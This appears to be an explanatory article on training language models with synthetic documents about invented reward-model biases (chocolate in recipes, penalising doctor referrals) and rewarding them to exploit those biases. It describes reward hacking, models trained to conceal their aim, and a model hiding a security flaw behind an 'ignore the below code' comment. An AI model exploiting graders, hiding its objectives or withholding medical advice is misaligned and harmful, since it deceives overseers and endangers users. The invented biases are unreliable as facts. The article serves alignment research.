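# Teaching language models fictional reward-model biases through synthetic documents

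## Reward models and the weaknesses a trained model can exploit

A reward model is a model that scores another model's answers during training. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They collect people's judgments of sample answers, train the reward model to predict those judgments, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that it scores highly. The scores are only an estimate of what people want, and where the estimate is wrong, a chatbot can score well with an answer that people would not choose.

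Since 2025, researchers have studied what happens when a language model reads about the errors of reward models. They generate documents that describe odd, invented weaknesses of reward models, such as giving a higher score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then train a language model on these documents, reward it for exploiting some of the weaknesses, and test whether it also exploits the others.

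### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge and varied collection of text. A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Nathan Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the right name, then continues into unrelated fragments, including a search query and a note about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of the presidency, then stops.

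Midtraining is training on documents after pretraining and before the model trains on conversations or tasks. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. Usually the documents are more specialised than in pretraining, with a lot of code or mathematics, and the phase is shorter than pretraining but longer than the fine-tuning that follows.

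In supervised fine-tuning, the model is still trained to predict the next word, but only on questions followed by good answers, so it learns to respond like an assistant.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grader is any process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model, a set of unit tests that check whether a program works, or a judge in an evaluation. When the grader is a reward model trained on people's judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

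Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model. It trains the model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives them, relative to its probabilities at the start of training. Lambert notes that the chosen answer can itself become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, because only the gap matters. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, gives the model a single answer to copy without showing it a worse one.

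### How comparisons become a score

A rater is a person or model whose judgments of answers supply the training signal. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert explains, both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. The rater picks the less bad answer even when both are wrong.

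To turn these picks into scores, most developers use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added part that outputs one number. Say it gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B). Its predicted probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by lowering the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each choice. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

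Each comparison used to train a reward model records which answer a rater preferred, but usually not why. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, the reward model can fit the data partly by rewarding length. Raters also have biases, such as favoring answers that agree with them, and the reward model learns these too.

Such errors matter more once reinforcement learning begins, because the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive for this purpose, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model to label the training data for a second, proxy reward model. They then tracked the gold score as they optimised answers against the proxy, first with reinforcement learning and separately by sampling many answers and keeping the one the proxy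 scored highest. The gold score followed a different curve for each method, and both curves changed shape smoothly with the proxy's size.

Lambert writes that real quality typically improves for a while, then declines as the training score keeps rising. He describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer showed up on the other. The optimisation was working correctly, but the reward model it used as a target was slightly inaccurate.

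### A bias and a preference

A reward-model bias is a feature of an answer that a reward model rewards or penalises even though it does not make the answer better or worse for people. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a user asks for French onion soup, and the reward model scores an ordinary recipe at 1 and the same recipe with a bar of chocolate in it at 3. By the formula above, it predicts that raters would pick the chocolate version 88 times in 100. If real raters would pick it only twice in 100, the reward model is biased towards chocolate.

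Suppose the reward model also gives an extra point to recipes that state how long the onions should cook. Raters do pick those recipes more often, because a cook can follow them, so this point reflects a human preference. The training algorithm can't distinguish it from the reward for chocolate, because it receives only a single number for each answer, and both features raise that number.

A model exploits a bias when it includes in its answer a feature that, as far as it has learned, a biased grader favours. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

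### Learning by trial and learning from text

A language model can pick up a bias without any information about the grader. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a real case in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to its training of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, when it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes.

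Trial and error is enough to explain this. Some answers happened to contain a goblin, those answers scored higher, and training made goblins more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can consistently earn high reward this way without representing the idea of reward. They reserve the term reward-seeking for models that represent the grader and act on their beliefs about it.

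However, reinforcement through trial and error can only strengthen what a model already does now and then. A model that never puts chocolate in onion soup never receives the extra points for it, so training never pushes the model toward adding it.

A language model can learn about a reward model's biases from text, without discovering them by trial and error. Pretraining data includes papers, blog posts and news articles about how developers train language models. A model can learn from such text that graders favour long answers, even if it was never rewarded for length, but it may not act on that knowledge. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models trained on invented documents answered direct questions in line with the documents, but the same information often did not show in their behaviour on other tasks. Reward is an obvious candidate for what leads a model to exploit a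 bias it knows about, and it need not be reward for exploiting that particular bias.

### An experiment with invented biases

The central experiment tests that possibility. Researchers train a language model on generated documents that present a list of invented reward-model biases as scientific findings. They then reinforce answers that exploit most of these biases, called the rewarded biases. Finally, they test the model on the rest, called the held-out biases, which appear in the documents but which the model was never rewarded for exploiting.

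Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first version in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). According to a brief summary by Højmark and colleagues, the documents gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the design more fully in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, where they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which anyone can download.

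The documents describe 52 biases and refer to an invented study from the University of Oxford. Besides the bias about chocolate, one favours Python variable names in camelCase (likeThis), although Python programmers conventionally use underscores (like_this). Another penalises health advice that sends the user to a doctor. Sheshadri and colleagues call the document stage midtraining even though their starting model had already learned to converse. The documents are in a plain format without chat turns, and the stage is meant to imitate additional pretraining. Both the original and the replication also trained the model to conceal its aim.

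An experiment that used a real reward-model bias, such as a preference for longer answers, would be hard to interpret. Any large language model's pretraining data includes many remarks about long answers, and an earlier round of RLHF may already have rewarded the model for length. If its answers grew longer after training on the new documents, it would be unclear whether the documents, the earlier reward or something else was responsible.

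When the biases are invented, the researchers know which ones they rewarded and what the model has read about them, because they or their colleagues generated all of it. OpenAI, by contrast, discovered that it had been rewarding mentions of creatures only after mentions of goblins had spread. The model also had no reason to link the invented behaviours before reading the documents, since ordinary text does not connect chocolate in soup with the spelling of variable names. If rewarding one behaviour brings out the other, the documents are the most likely connection.

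The isolation is good but not perfect. Several of the invented biases involve adding something unrequested to the answer, such as a film recommendation, a reminder to vote or a question about the user's favourite sports team. Rewarding a model for some of these could teach it a general habit of adding odd extras, with little help from the documents. Reward models themselves are also real, and a model pretrained on recent text probably has some notion of what they are and what they do in training. The invented findings build on that notion.

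Researchers call a model like this, which they have deliberately given a known flaw in order to study it, a model organism. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose. The main advantage of model organisms is that researchers know the right answer in advance. For example, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and then checked whether their measurement method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. Researchers can't run this check on an ordinary model because nobody knows beforehand what drives its behaviour.

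An artificial flaw may be shallower than one that develops by itself. Højmark and colleagues concede this about their three models, which they trained on relatively little data and which may have learned surface patterns more than deep preferences. Sheshadri and colleagues argue more confidently that their model has internalised its aim, citing as evidence that it also exploits the held-out biases.

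The strength of that evidence depends on what a model has learned when it exploits a bias it was never rewarded for exploiting. It may have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, or something narrower that produces the same behavior in the test. The strength also depends on whether the result carries over to accurate descriptions of the real people and models that rate a language model's responses. Those raters' weaknesses are less bizarre than a preference for chocolate in onion soup, and a language model may have been responding to them throughout its training.

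## Teaching a model false findings with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is further training on generated texts that look like pretraining data and treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers use it to teach a model false claims in roughly the way it learned true ones, by having it predict many such texts. The model in the central experiment learns about the 52 invented biases this way.

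### From an invented world to a training set

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in detail in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Most of the procedure comes from earlier projects, including the original experiment on reward-model biases.

The work begins with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. One of the claims Wang and colleagues used was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, with frozen butter in the batter. The description supplies background, supporting reasons and consequences, because the claim alone leaves too much open. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, which leaves open whether the length of a year on Earth would change. The universe context can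 settle such questions in advance, so that thousands of documents agree with each other.

The researchers then break the description down into key facts. For each fact, a language model lists types of document where it might naturally appear, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. The model then proposes specific ideas for each type and writes several documents for each idea. For the chocolate bias, a key fact might be that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and the documents might include a conference abstract and a food columnist's complaint.

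Finally, the language model criticises and rewrites each document. Wang and colleagues first reported that this step made a large difference, but they corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a later guide based on work in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the documents, recommends generating about five documents, reading them, and correcting the description and instructions before producing more.

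Training on the documents works as in pretraining. A document is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁, x₂, …, x_T, and training lowers the loss

L = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

Each P is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token after reading the tokens before it. The formula treats true and false documents the same way, and it doesn't reward the model for acting on what it reads. Training only makes the model better at predicting the text. But absorbing a claim helps the model predict thousands of varied documents that presuppose it.

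Both groups usually trained on 40,000 documents per claim. Slocum and colleagues' documents averaged about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per claim, and each set cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models' answers typically began to favour the false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, although the least plausible claims needed more. Anthropic researchers used much more text in a study of documents about reward hacking. They generated two corpora of 92.3 million and 149.9 million tokens, and most of the change in behaviour came within roughly the first 59 million. They called the large volume of text a key limitation.

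Synthetic documents seem to be an adequate substitute for real ones. Wang and colleagues collected news articles about events after a model's training data ended, then compared them with synthetic documents about the same kind of event, using equal numbers of tokens. The model learned the new information about as well from the synthetic documents, and sometimes better.

### The corpus on 52 biases

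Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model on the documents from the original experiment and released those documents. The documents attribute the discovery of the biases to "Thompson et al.", the invented Oxford study. In one answer, the trained model dates the study to December 2024. The following examples show the range of the supposed findings.

| Kind of answer | What reward models supposedly do |
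|---|---|
| Recipes | Give a higher score if the ingredients include chocolate |
| Python code | Give a higher score for variable names in camelCase |
| Answers with numbers in them | Give a higher score for needless decimal places, as in "31.0 days" |
| Answers that mention a country | Give a higher score for its population in parentheses |
| Answers that contrast two things | Give a higher score for a compare-and-contrast list |
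| Answers about sports | Give a higher score for asking about the user's favourite teams |
| Answers about plants | Give a lower score for scientific names |
| Health advice | Give a lower score for telling the user to see a doctor |

Nine of the biases apply only to answers in particular languages. About a dozen are penalties, which a model exploits by leaving out whatever is penalised. This is harder to recognise, since an answer about oak trees may lack the Latin name just because it is short.

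Most of the biases lead to odd answers, but the one about doctors could lead to dangerous ones. Sheshadri and colleagues give example test questions for it, including one from a user who has been vomiting blood for two days and wants home remedies. A model that exploits the bias would suggest remedies without advising the user to get medical help.

Sheshadri and colleagues do not give the size of the corpus, so it is unclear how much text supports each bias. The prestige of the supposed source probably matters little. Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite one set of documents in several ways, attributing the claims to famous people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. The models accepted the claims equally well each time. Consistency with the universe context and direct statements of the claim mattered much more than prestige, and also more than realism. Models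 can learn to trust one source over another, but they may need evidence to do it. In *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 learned to repeat the reports of the more reliable of two invented news outlets after training on text that confirmed many of that outlet's reports.

How to interpret the experiment depends partly on whether the documents describe only what reward models prefer, or also state that AI assistants have picked up these habits and really do put chocolate in their recipes. If the documents include the second claim, a model could add chocolate without any regard for reward, just because it has read that systems like itself do so.

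The evidence on this point is indirect. Sheshadri and colleagues word the biases as claims about reward models alone, such as "Reward models rate recipes more highly when they include chocolate as an ingredient", but the trained model also made claims about language models. When a user asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds, it called this a common trait among AI language models and blamed biased reward models. When the researchers had it write a user's message, it wrote as a user who had read studies showing that AI models tend to add unnecessary decimal places.

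These answers suggest that the documents also describe how AI models behave. They don't prove it, because a model that had read only about biased reward models could have inferred the effect on other models. An explanation of the experiment should therefore not depend on the documents being only about reward models.

### In what sense the model believes the claims

Wang and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. Slocum and colleagues developed more demanding tests of how deeply a model holds such a belief. They tried to implant 24 false claims, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model that Sheshadri and colleagues also used.

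The claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had read nothing to contradict them. Others were false but conceivable reports of earlier events. A third group were technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest, such as the cubic law of gravity, were absurd to anyone with basic knowledge.

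One set of tests measured whether a model uses a claim when nobody asks about it. A model trained on the documents about cakes wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimated a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted 450°F or 350°F better. Models trained with SDF usually acted in line with the false claim on practical tasks, except with the absurd claims. The implanted claims also affected their estimates and reasoning about consequences.

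Stating a false claim in the prompt produced similar results to document training on these tests, but the two methods differed when Slocum and colleagues challenged the claim. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly held on to it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. Slocum and colleagues also implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the beliefs.

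*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found the same advantage over a more elaborate use of the prompt. A model was trained to accept new facts from a prompt, using synthetic documents that were each preceded by the relevant facts. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model abandoned its beliefs more easily in long arguments than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

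Højmark and colleagues give two reasons for using documents rather than prompts in experiments about graders. A model may disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt. It may also recognise a prompt that mentions a grader's preferences as a test, and do what it expects the evaluator to approve of. Training on documents avoids putting this clue in the prompt.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones on general topics. It mostly classified the implanted false claims as true and the original facts as false. In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes caught most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier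 events. Even when a probe catches a false claim, the model may still believe it, because the probe may be detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words expressing surprise.

SDF worked worst on the absurd claims. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about cubic gravity used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but chose the correct law when they showed it descriptions of both and asked which was more likely to be true.

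The invented biases are strange, but they contradict little in a model's pretraining data, which may contain nothing about how reward models score soup with chocolate in it. The biases are probably more like the plausible claims than like cubic gravity, although Sheshadri and colleagues do not report tests of this kind on them. Teaching 52 claims together may also work differently from teaching one, and Slocum and colleagues caution that they studied isolated facts rather than large connected systems of belief.

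A model may not need to believe deeply in a bias to exploit it. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the documents claimed that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When the researchers told the model to hide a security flaw in its code, it sometimes added such a comment, even though it almost always judged the claim false when comparing it directly with the true version. A model might likewise add chocolate to a recipe and still reject the Oxford study if asked to evaluate the evidence.

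### The document tag and ordinary text

Training on thousands of documents about one subject also makes a model more likely to bring up that subject. Slocum and colleagues call this increased salience. They trained one model on documents claiming that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. When asked to help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model gave one sample answer that included the drug's supposed trial results and a character whose sister had died of ALS.

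They reduced the problem in two ways. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model did not train on only one topic. They also started every synthetic document with the same short tag and masked it, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so the model reads the tag but does not learn to produce it. The model learns that text about the claim tends to follow the tag, and ordinary conversations have no tag to prompt such text.

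The tag was the more effective of the two measures, and together they had little effect on how deeply the model believed the claim. Masking the tag was important because belief in the claim weakened when Slocum and colleagues included the tag in the loss. Even with both measures, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the original experiment on reward-model biases also used a tag, which they left out of their replication. Their model may therefore be more likely to bring up the contents of its documents. If it puts chocolate in a soup, part of the reason could be that it was recently trained on so many documents about chocolate in recipes. The effect of later reward therefore has to be measured against the model's rate of exploitation right after training on the documents.

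Salience can also change behaviour in a direction that the documents do not recommend. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of an early version of OpenAI's o3, one on documents saying that graders reward honesty and the other on documents saying that they reward completing the task. Both copies broke promises less often than before, probably because both sets of documents discussed honesty and promises at length. The researchers could still measure the effect of the grader's supposed preference by comparing the two copies.

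### Stating a fact and acting on it

The wording of the prompt is one reason a model may know about a bias but not act on it. A direct question contains words from the documents, such as "reward model" and "chocolate", which help the model retrieve the claim. A request for an onion soup recipe contains neither, so to exploit the bias deliberately, the model has to retrieve the claim without that help and connect it with the possibility that a reward model will score its answer.

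Berglund and colleagues studied this ability in 2023 and called it out-of-context reasoning. They define it as recalling facts learned in training and using them when the prompt does not directly refer to them. In-context reasoning, by contrast, relies on information in the prompt. They were interested in this ability because a model that had read papers about a safety test might recognise the test and know how to pass it, even on the first attempt.

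The researchers invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them, without any examples of their answers. One description stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the trained model to respond as Pangolin to an English question. When the training set contained 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, which was not clearly better than its 2% before training. With 300 different paraphrases instead, it performed the right task 17% of the time.

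The task was even harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, because the model then had to combine two facts, that the company made Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best model scored only 9% across the seven chatbots. Yet even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly when asked for them, so the weakness was in acting on the information.

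The advantage of paraphrases helps explain why SDF uses so many types of document. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Training on these was enough for the model to answer direct questions in line with the false claim, and more variety hardly improved those answers. But variety helped a great deal on practical tasks and estimates, apparently because training on a claim in many settings makes it easier for the model to use in a new one.

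The order of the information may matter too. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not produce his name after the words "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Documents about biases may often mention reward models first and then their preference for chocolate in recipes, whereas a user might start by asking for a soup recipe. If a similar limitation applies here, documents that present the information in different orders should make the bias easier to exploit.

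Later in 2023, *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans) tested what happens when descriptions conflict with examples. Meinke and Evans trained Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant gave advice about broken objects but refused to advise on injured body parts. They added statements that the assistant should help with certain body parts that did not appear in the conversations. The statements made the model slightly more willing to help with those body parts. Meinke and Evans compare the effect to raising a 1% chance of answering to 3%, although the average shift they report, 0.58 in log-odds, would raise it to just under 2%. In a related task, statements had a similar influence on models from 330 million to 175 billion parameters, and the influence grew surprisingly little with size.

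These early results came from small sets of short statements and older models, so they don't contradict the much larger effects that Slocum and colleagues obtained with tens of thousands of documents. They show that a description can have a real but weak influence on behaviour, especially when a model has already learned a different habit from examples. This applies to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had learned to write normal recipes long before it was trained on documents about Thompson et al.

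Further training can strengthen that influence. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, including Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained it in several rounds on answers with a growing share of such words, without naming Axolotl. The model used more of these words than a control model trained on the same answers but not the descriptions. The descriptions apparently made the behaviour easier to learn.

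Berglund and colleagues had already combined descriptions with reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions and a control copy on the same data without those of Pangolin. Both then wrote film reviews in response to an English prompt that mentioned Pangolin but not German. For a review y, the reward was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y)

where sentiment(y) is a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the review is, and german(y) is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The control copy learned to write glowing reviews in English and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. It never discovered the bonus for German. The copy that had read about Pangolin was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

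The documents led the model to try answering in German, and reinforcement then made this a habit. The habit soon stopped depending on the descriptions, and after training the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. But the experiment rewarded the exact behaviour described in the documents, so it could not show whether rewarding one described behaviour would bring out another.

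## Rewarding some biases and testing the others

Sheshadri and colleagues rewarded their model for exploiting 46 of the invented biases and held out five others to test whether rewarding one described behaviour brings out another. The documents describe one more bias, which the researchers used in a separate stage. It is probably the supposed penalty for admitting that RLHF has flaws.

According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the original experiment by Marks and colleagues used two methods to reward some of the biases. It started with supervised fine-tuning on answers that a model had written under a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message), and then used reinforcement learning. The replication used only DPO for this step, because reinforcement learning can need complex infrastructure that open-source tools support poorly.

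### From six answers to training pairs

The DPO stage started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct after it had been trained on the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues took questions from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had the model write six answers to each.

For four of the six answers, the researchers used a system prompt that described the model as undergoing RLHF, with the goal of getting the highest possible score from a reward model. They also wrote the first lines of the model's response, which began a private plan to exploit the relevant biases from the Oxford study. The model completed the plan and then wrote an answer, and the researchers kept only the answer. Without the system prompt or the opening lines, the same model wrote the other two answers and exploited the biases less successfully.

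For each answer, a language model listed the biases that the answer had an opportunity to exploit and, in a separate step, the biases that it did exploit. The reward was the number of biases that appeared on both lists. Mentioning chocolate in a reply about income tax would earn nothing, because the chocolate bias is about recipes.

This grader rewarded answers only for exploiting the biases on the list, not for accuracy or helpfulness. It was not a reward model trained on raters' judgments. In effect, the researchers made the invented findings true for this one model, because answers with the odd features earned higher rewards.

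An example with invented scores shows how the answers become training data. Suppose a user asks for a fondue recipe for a Swiss-themed dinner, and the rewarded biases include those about chocolate, decimal places and the population of countries.

| Answer | System prompt to maximise reward | Biases exploited | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Chocolate in the fondue, "400.0 g" of cheese, the population of Switzerland in parentheses | 3 |
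| B | Yes | Chocolate and decimal places | 2 |
| C | Yes | Decimal places | 1 |
| D | Yes | Population | 1 |
| E | No | None | 0 |
| F | No | None | 0 |

The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones. Here A and B become chosen answers, E and F become rejected answers, and C and D are not used.

Before training, the researchers removed any data in which a held-out bias was applicable or exploited. For example, if the bias about favourite sports teams were held out, they would remove a conversation about snacks for a football match, even if no answer asked about the user's team. They released a dataset of about 63,300 rows through the auditing-agents account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

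The 46 rewarded biases can't all have earned points equally often. Numbers appear in answers on almost any subject, so the bias about decimal places could often apply. Recipes are rarer, and a bias about a particular language applies only to answers in that language. The model probably earned most of its reward from a much smaller set of biases that apply often.

### What DPO does with a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the goal of ordinary RLHF. That goal is to maximise the reward r(y) for the model's answers y, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the model at the start of this stage, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. For any given prompt, the model that best meets this goal gives each answer the probability

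π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with a high reward become more likely than they were under the reference model, and the change is greater when β is small. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

In practice Z is too expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out. For a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

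L = −log σ(β log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − β log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the same loss that developers use to train a reward model, except that the language model's own probabilities take the place of the scores.

With answers A and E from the example and a β of 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69, because the model is identical to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and σ is 0.5. If training then raises the log-probability of A by 4 and lowers that of E by 6, the difference is 10, and multiplying it by β gives 1. The loss falls to −log 0.73, or 0.31. The pair also has less influence on further training, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or barely separates. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

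This formula does not include the rewards of 3 and 0. Once the researchers have formed the pairs, DPO treats a preference for A over E exactly like a preference for B over E, although B exploits one fewer bias. Training favours the features that distinguish A from E, while the features they share, such as sensible instructions for melting cheese, tend to cancel out.

At each stage, Sheshadri and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and froze the adapters from earlier stages. The DPO stage therefore could not overwrite the adapter trained on the documents, though it could counteract that adapter's effects.

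### The results on ten biases

To test the model, Sheshadri and colleagues used all five held-out biases and five of the 46 rewarded ones. Claude wrote 100 questions for each bias. The model answered every question once, and a language model judged whether the answer exploited the corresponding bias.

DPO increased exploitation of both the rewarded and the held-out biases. Supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers from the same data increased exploitation of the rewarded biases by less, and reduced exploitation of the held-out ones.

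| Training after the documents | Exploitation of rewarded biases | Exploitation of held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | Rose strongly | Rose strongly |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers | Rose less | Fell |

These changes are relative to the model trained only on the documents. Since supervised fine-tuning could reduce exploitation of the held-out biases below that model's level, training on the documents alone must already have led to some exploitation, or at least to some answers that the judge counted as exploitation. DPO increased exploitation of the held-out biases above that level.

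The increase on the five held-out biases is the main evidence that rewarding some biases can affect the others. A model that had learned 46 separate habits would not be expected to change its behaviour on the other five, unless some of those habits also happened to fit them. That possibility is hard to dismiss with only five held-out biases, because large changes on one or two that resemble rewarded biases could raise the average. A hundred questions are enough to measure the rate for a single bias to within about ten percentage points, but asking more questions would not show how the model treats a sixth held-out bias.

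Sheshadri and colleagues told Claude to write questions that offered an obvious opportunity to exploit the bias, but where doing so would be clearly inappropriate. For the chocolate bias, their examples include requests for hummus, sushi rice and a martini. For the bias about sports teams, one example is a question about the diameter of a regulation basketball.

Questions like these make the results easier to interpret, because a model might put chocolate in a cake for ordinary reasons but has no ordinary reason to put it in hummus. But they don't measure how often the model would exploit the biases in everyday use. The model may miss less obvious opportunities in a long conversation, but it may also be more willing to exploit a bias when the result looks less absurd.

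Another weakness is that the researchers used the same classification instructions to reward answers in training and to score them in the test. If the classifier tended to detect biases in answers that didn't have them, DPO could have taught the model to produce answers that triggered this mistake, and the test would have counted them as exploitation. This is less of a worry for an obvious feature, such as chocolate in a list of ingredients, than for the penalties, which are harder to recognise. Having people score a sample of the answers would help show whether this happened.

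### Why supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect

Sheshadri and colleagues were surprised that exploitation fell after supervised fine-tuning. The chosen answers came mostly from a model that was trying to exploit every relevant bias, so one might expect a model that imitated them to exploit the held-out biases more too.

They suggest that this happened because the filter was imperfect. It relied on a classifier to recognise both when an answer exploited a held-out bias and when an answer merely had an opportunity to. If the classifier was better at recognising exploitation than opportunities, the remaining answers would have been a misleading sample.

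Suppose, with invented numbers, that a held-out bias applied to 100 of the high-scoring answers, and 60 of them exploited it. The filter removes all 60. It also removes 30 of the other 40, but fails to recognise that the bias applied to the last ten. Those ten stay in the training data, and because none of them exploits the bias, the model learns from them to answer normally where it applies, although most of the answers before filtering exploited it. The rewarded biases don't have this problem, because the researchers did not filter the data for those biases.

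The same ten answers would do less harm with DPO, because the rejected answer in each pair would usually not exploit the held-out bias either, so the absence of that bias would not distinguish the two answers. The pair would still differ in the rewarded biases, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the model learns from this difference to exploit whatever biases apply.

The classifier was instructed to mark every opportunity but also to leave out subtle or borderline ones, so some filtering errors were likely. Many of the opportunities it missed were therefore probably subtle, whereas those in the test questions were obvious. The explanation works only if the model learned restraint from subtle cases and applied it to obvious ones. That is possible, but Sheshadri and colleagues offer the explanation only as a hypothesis and report no test of it. One simple test would be to repeat the supervised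 fine-tuning with a stricter filter. If exploitation of the held-out biases still fell, the leftover answers could not be the main cause.

DPO may also have an advantage unrelated to filtering. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how models learn to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They asked models factual multiple-choice questions, then challenged the correct answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" The open model OLMo-3-7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO training on a large set of preference pairs, and 32% of the time afterwards.

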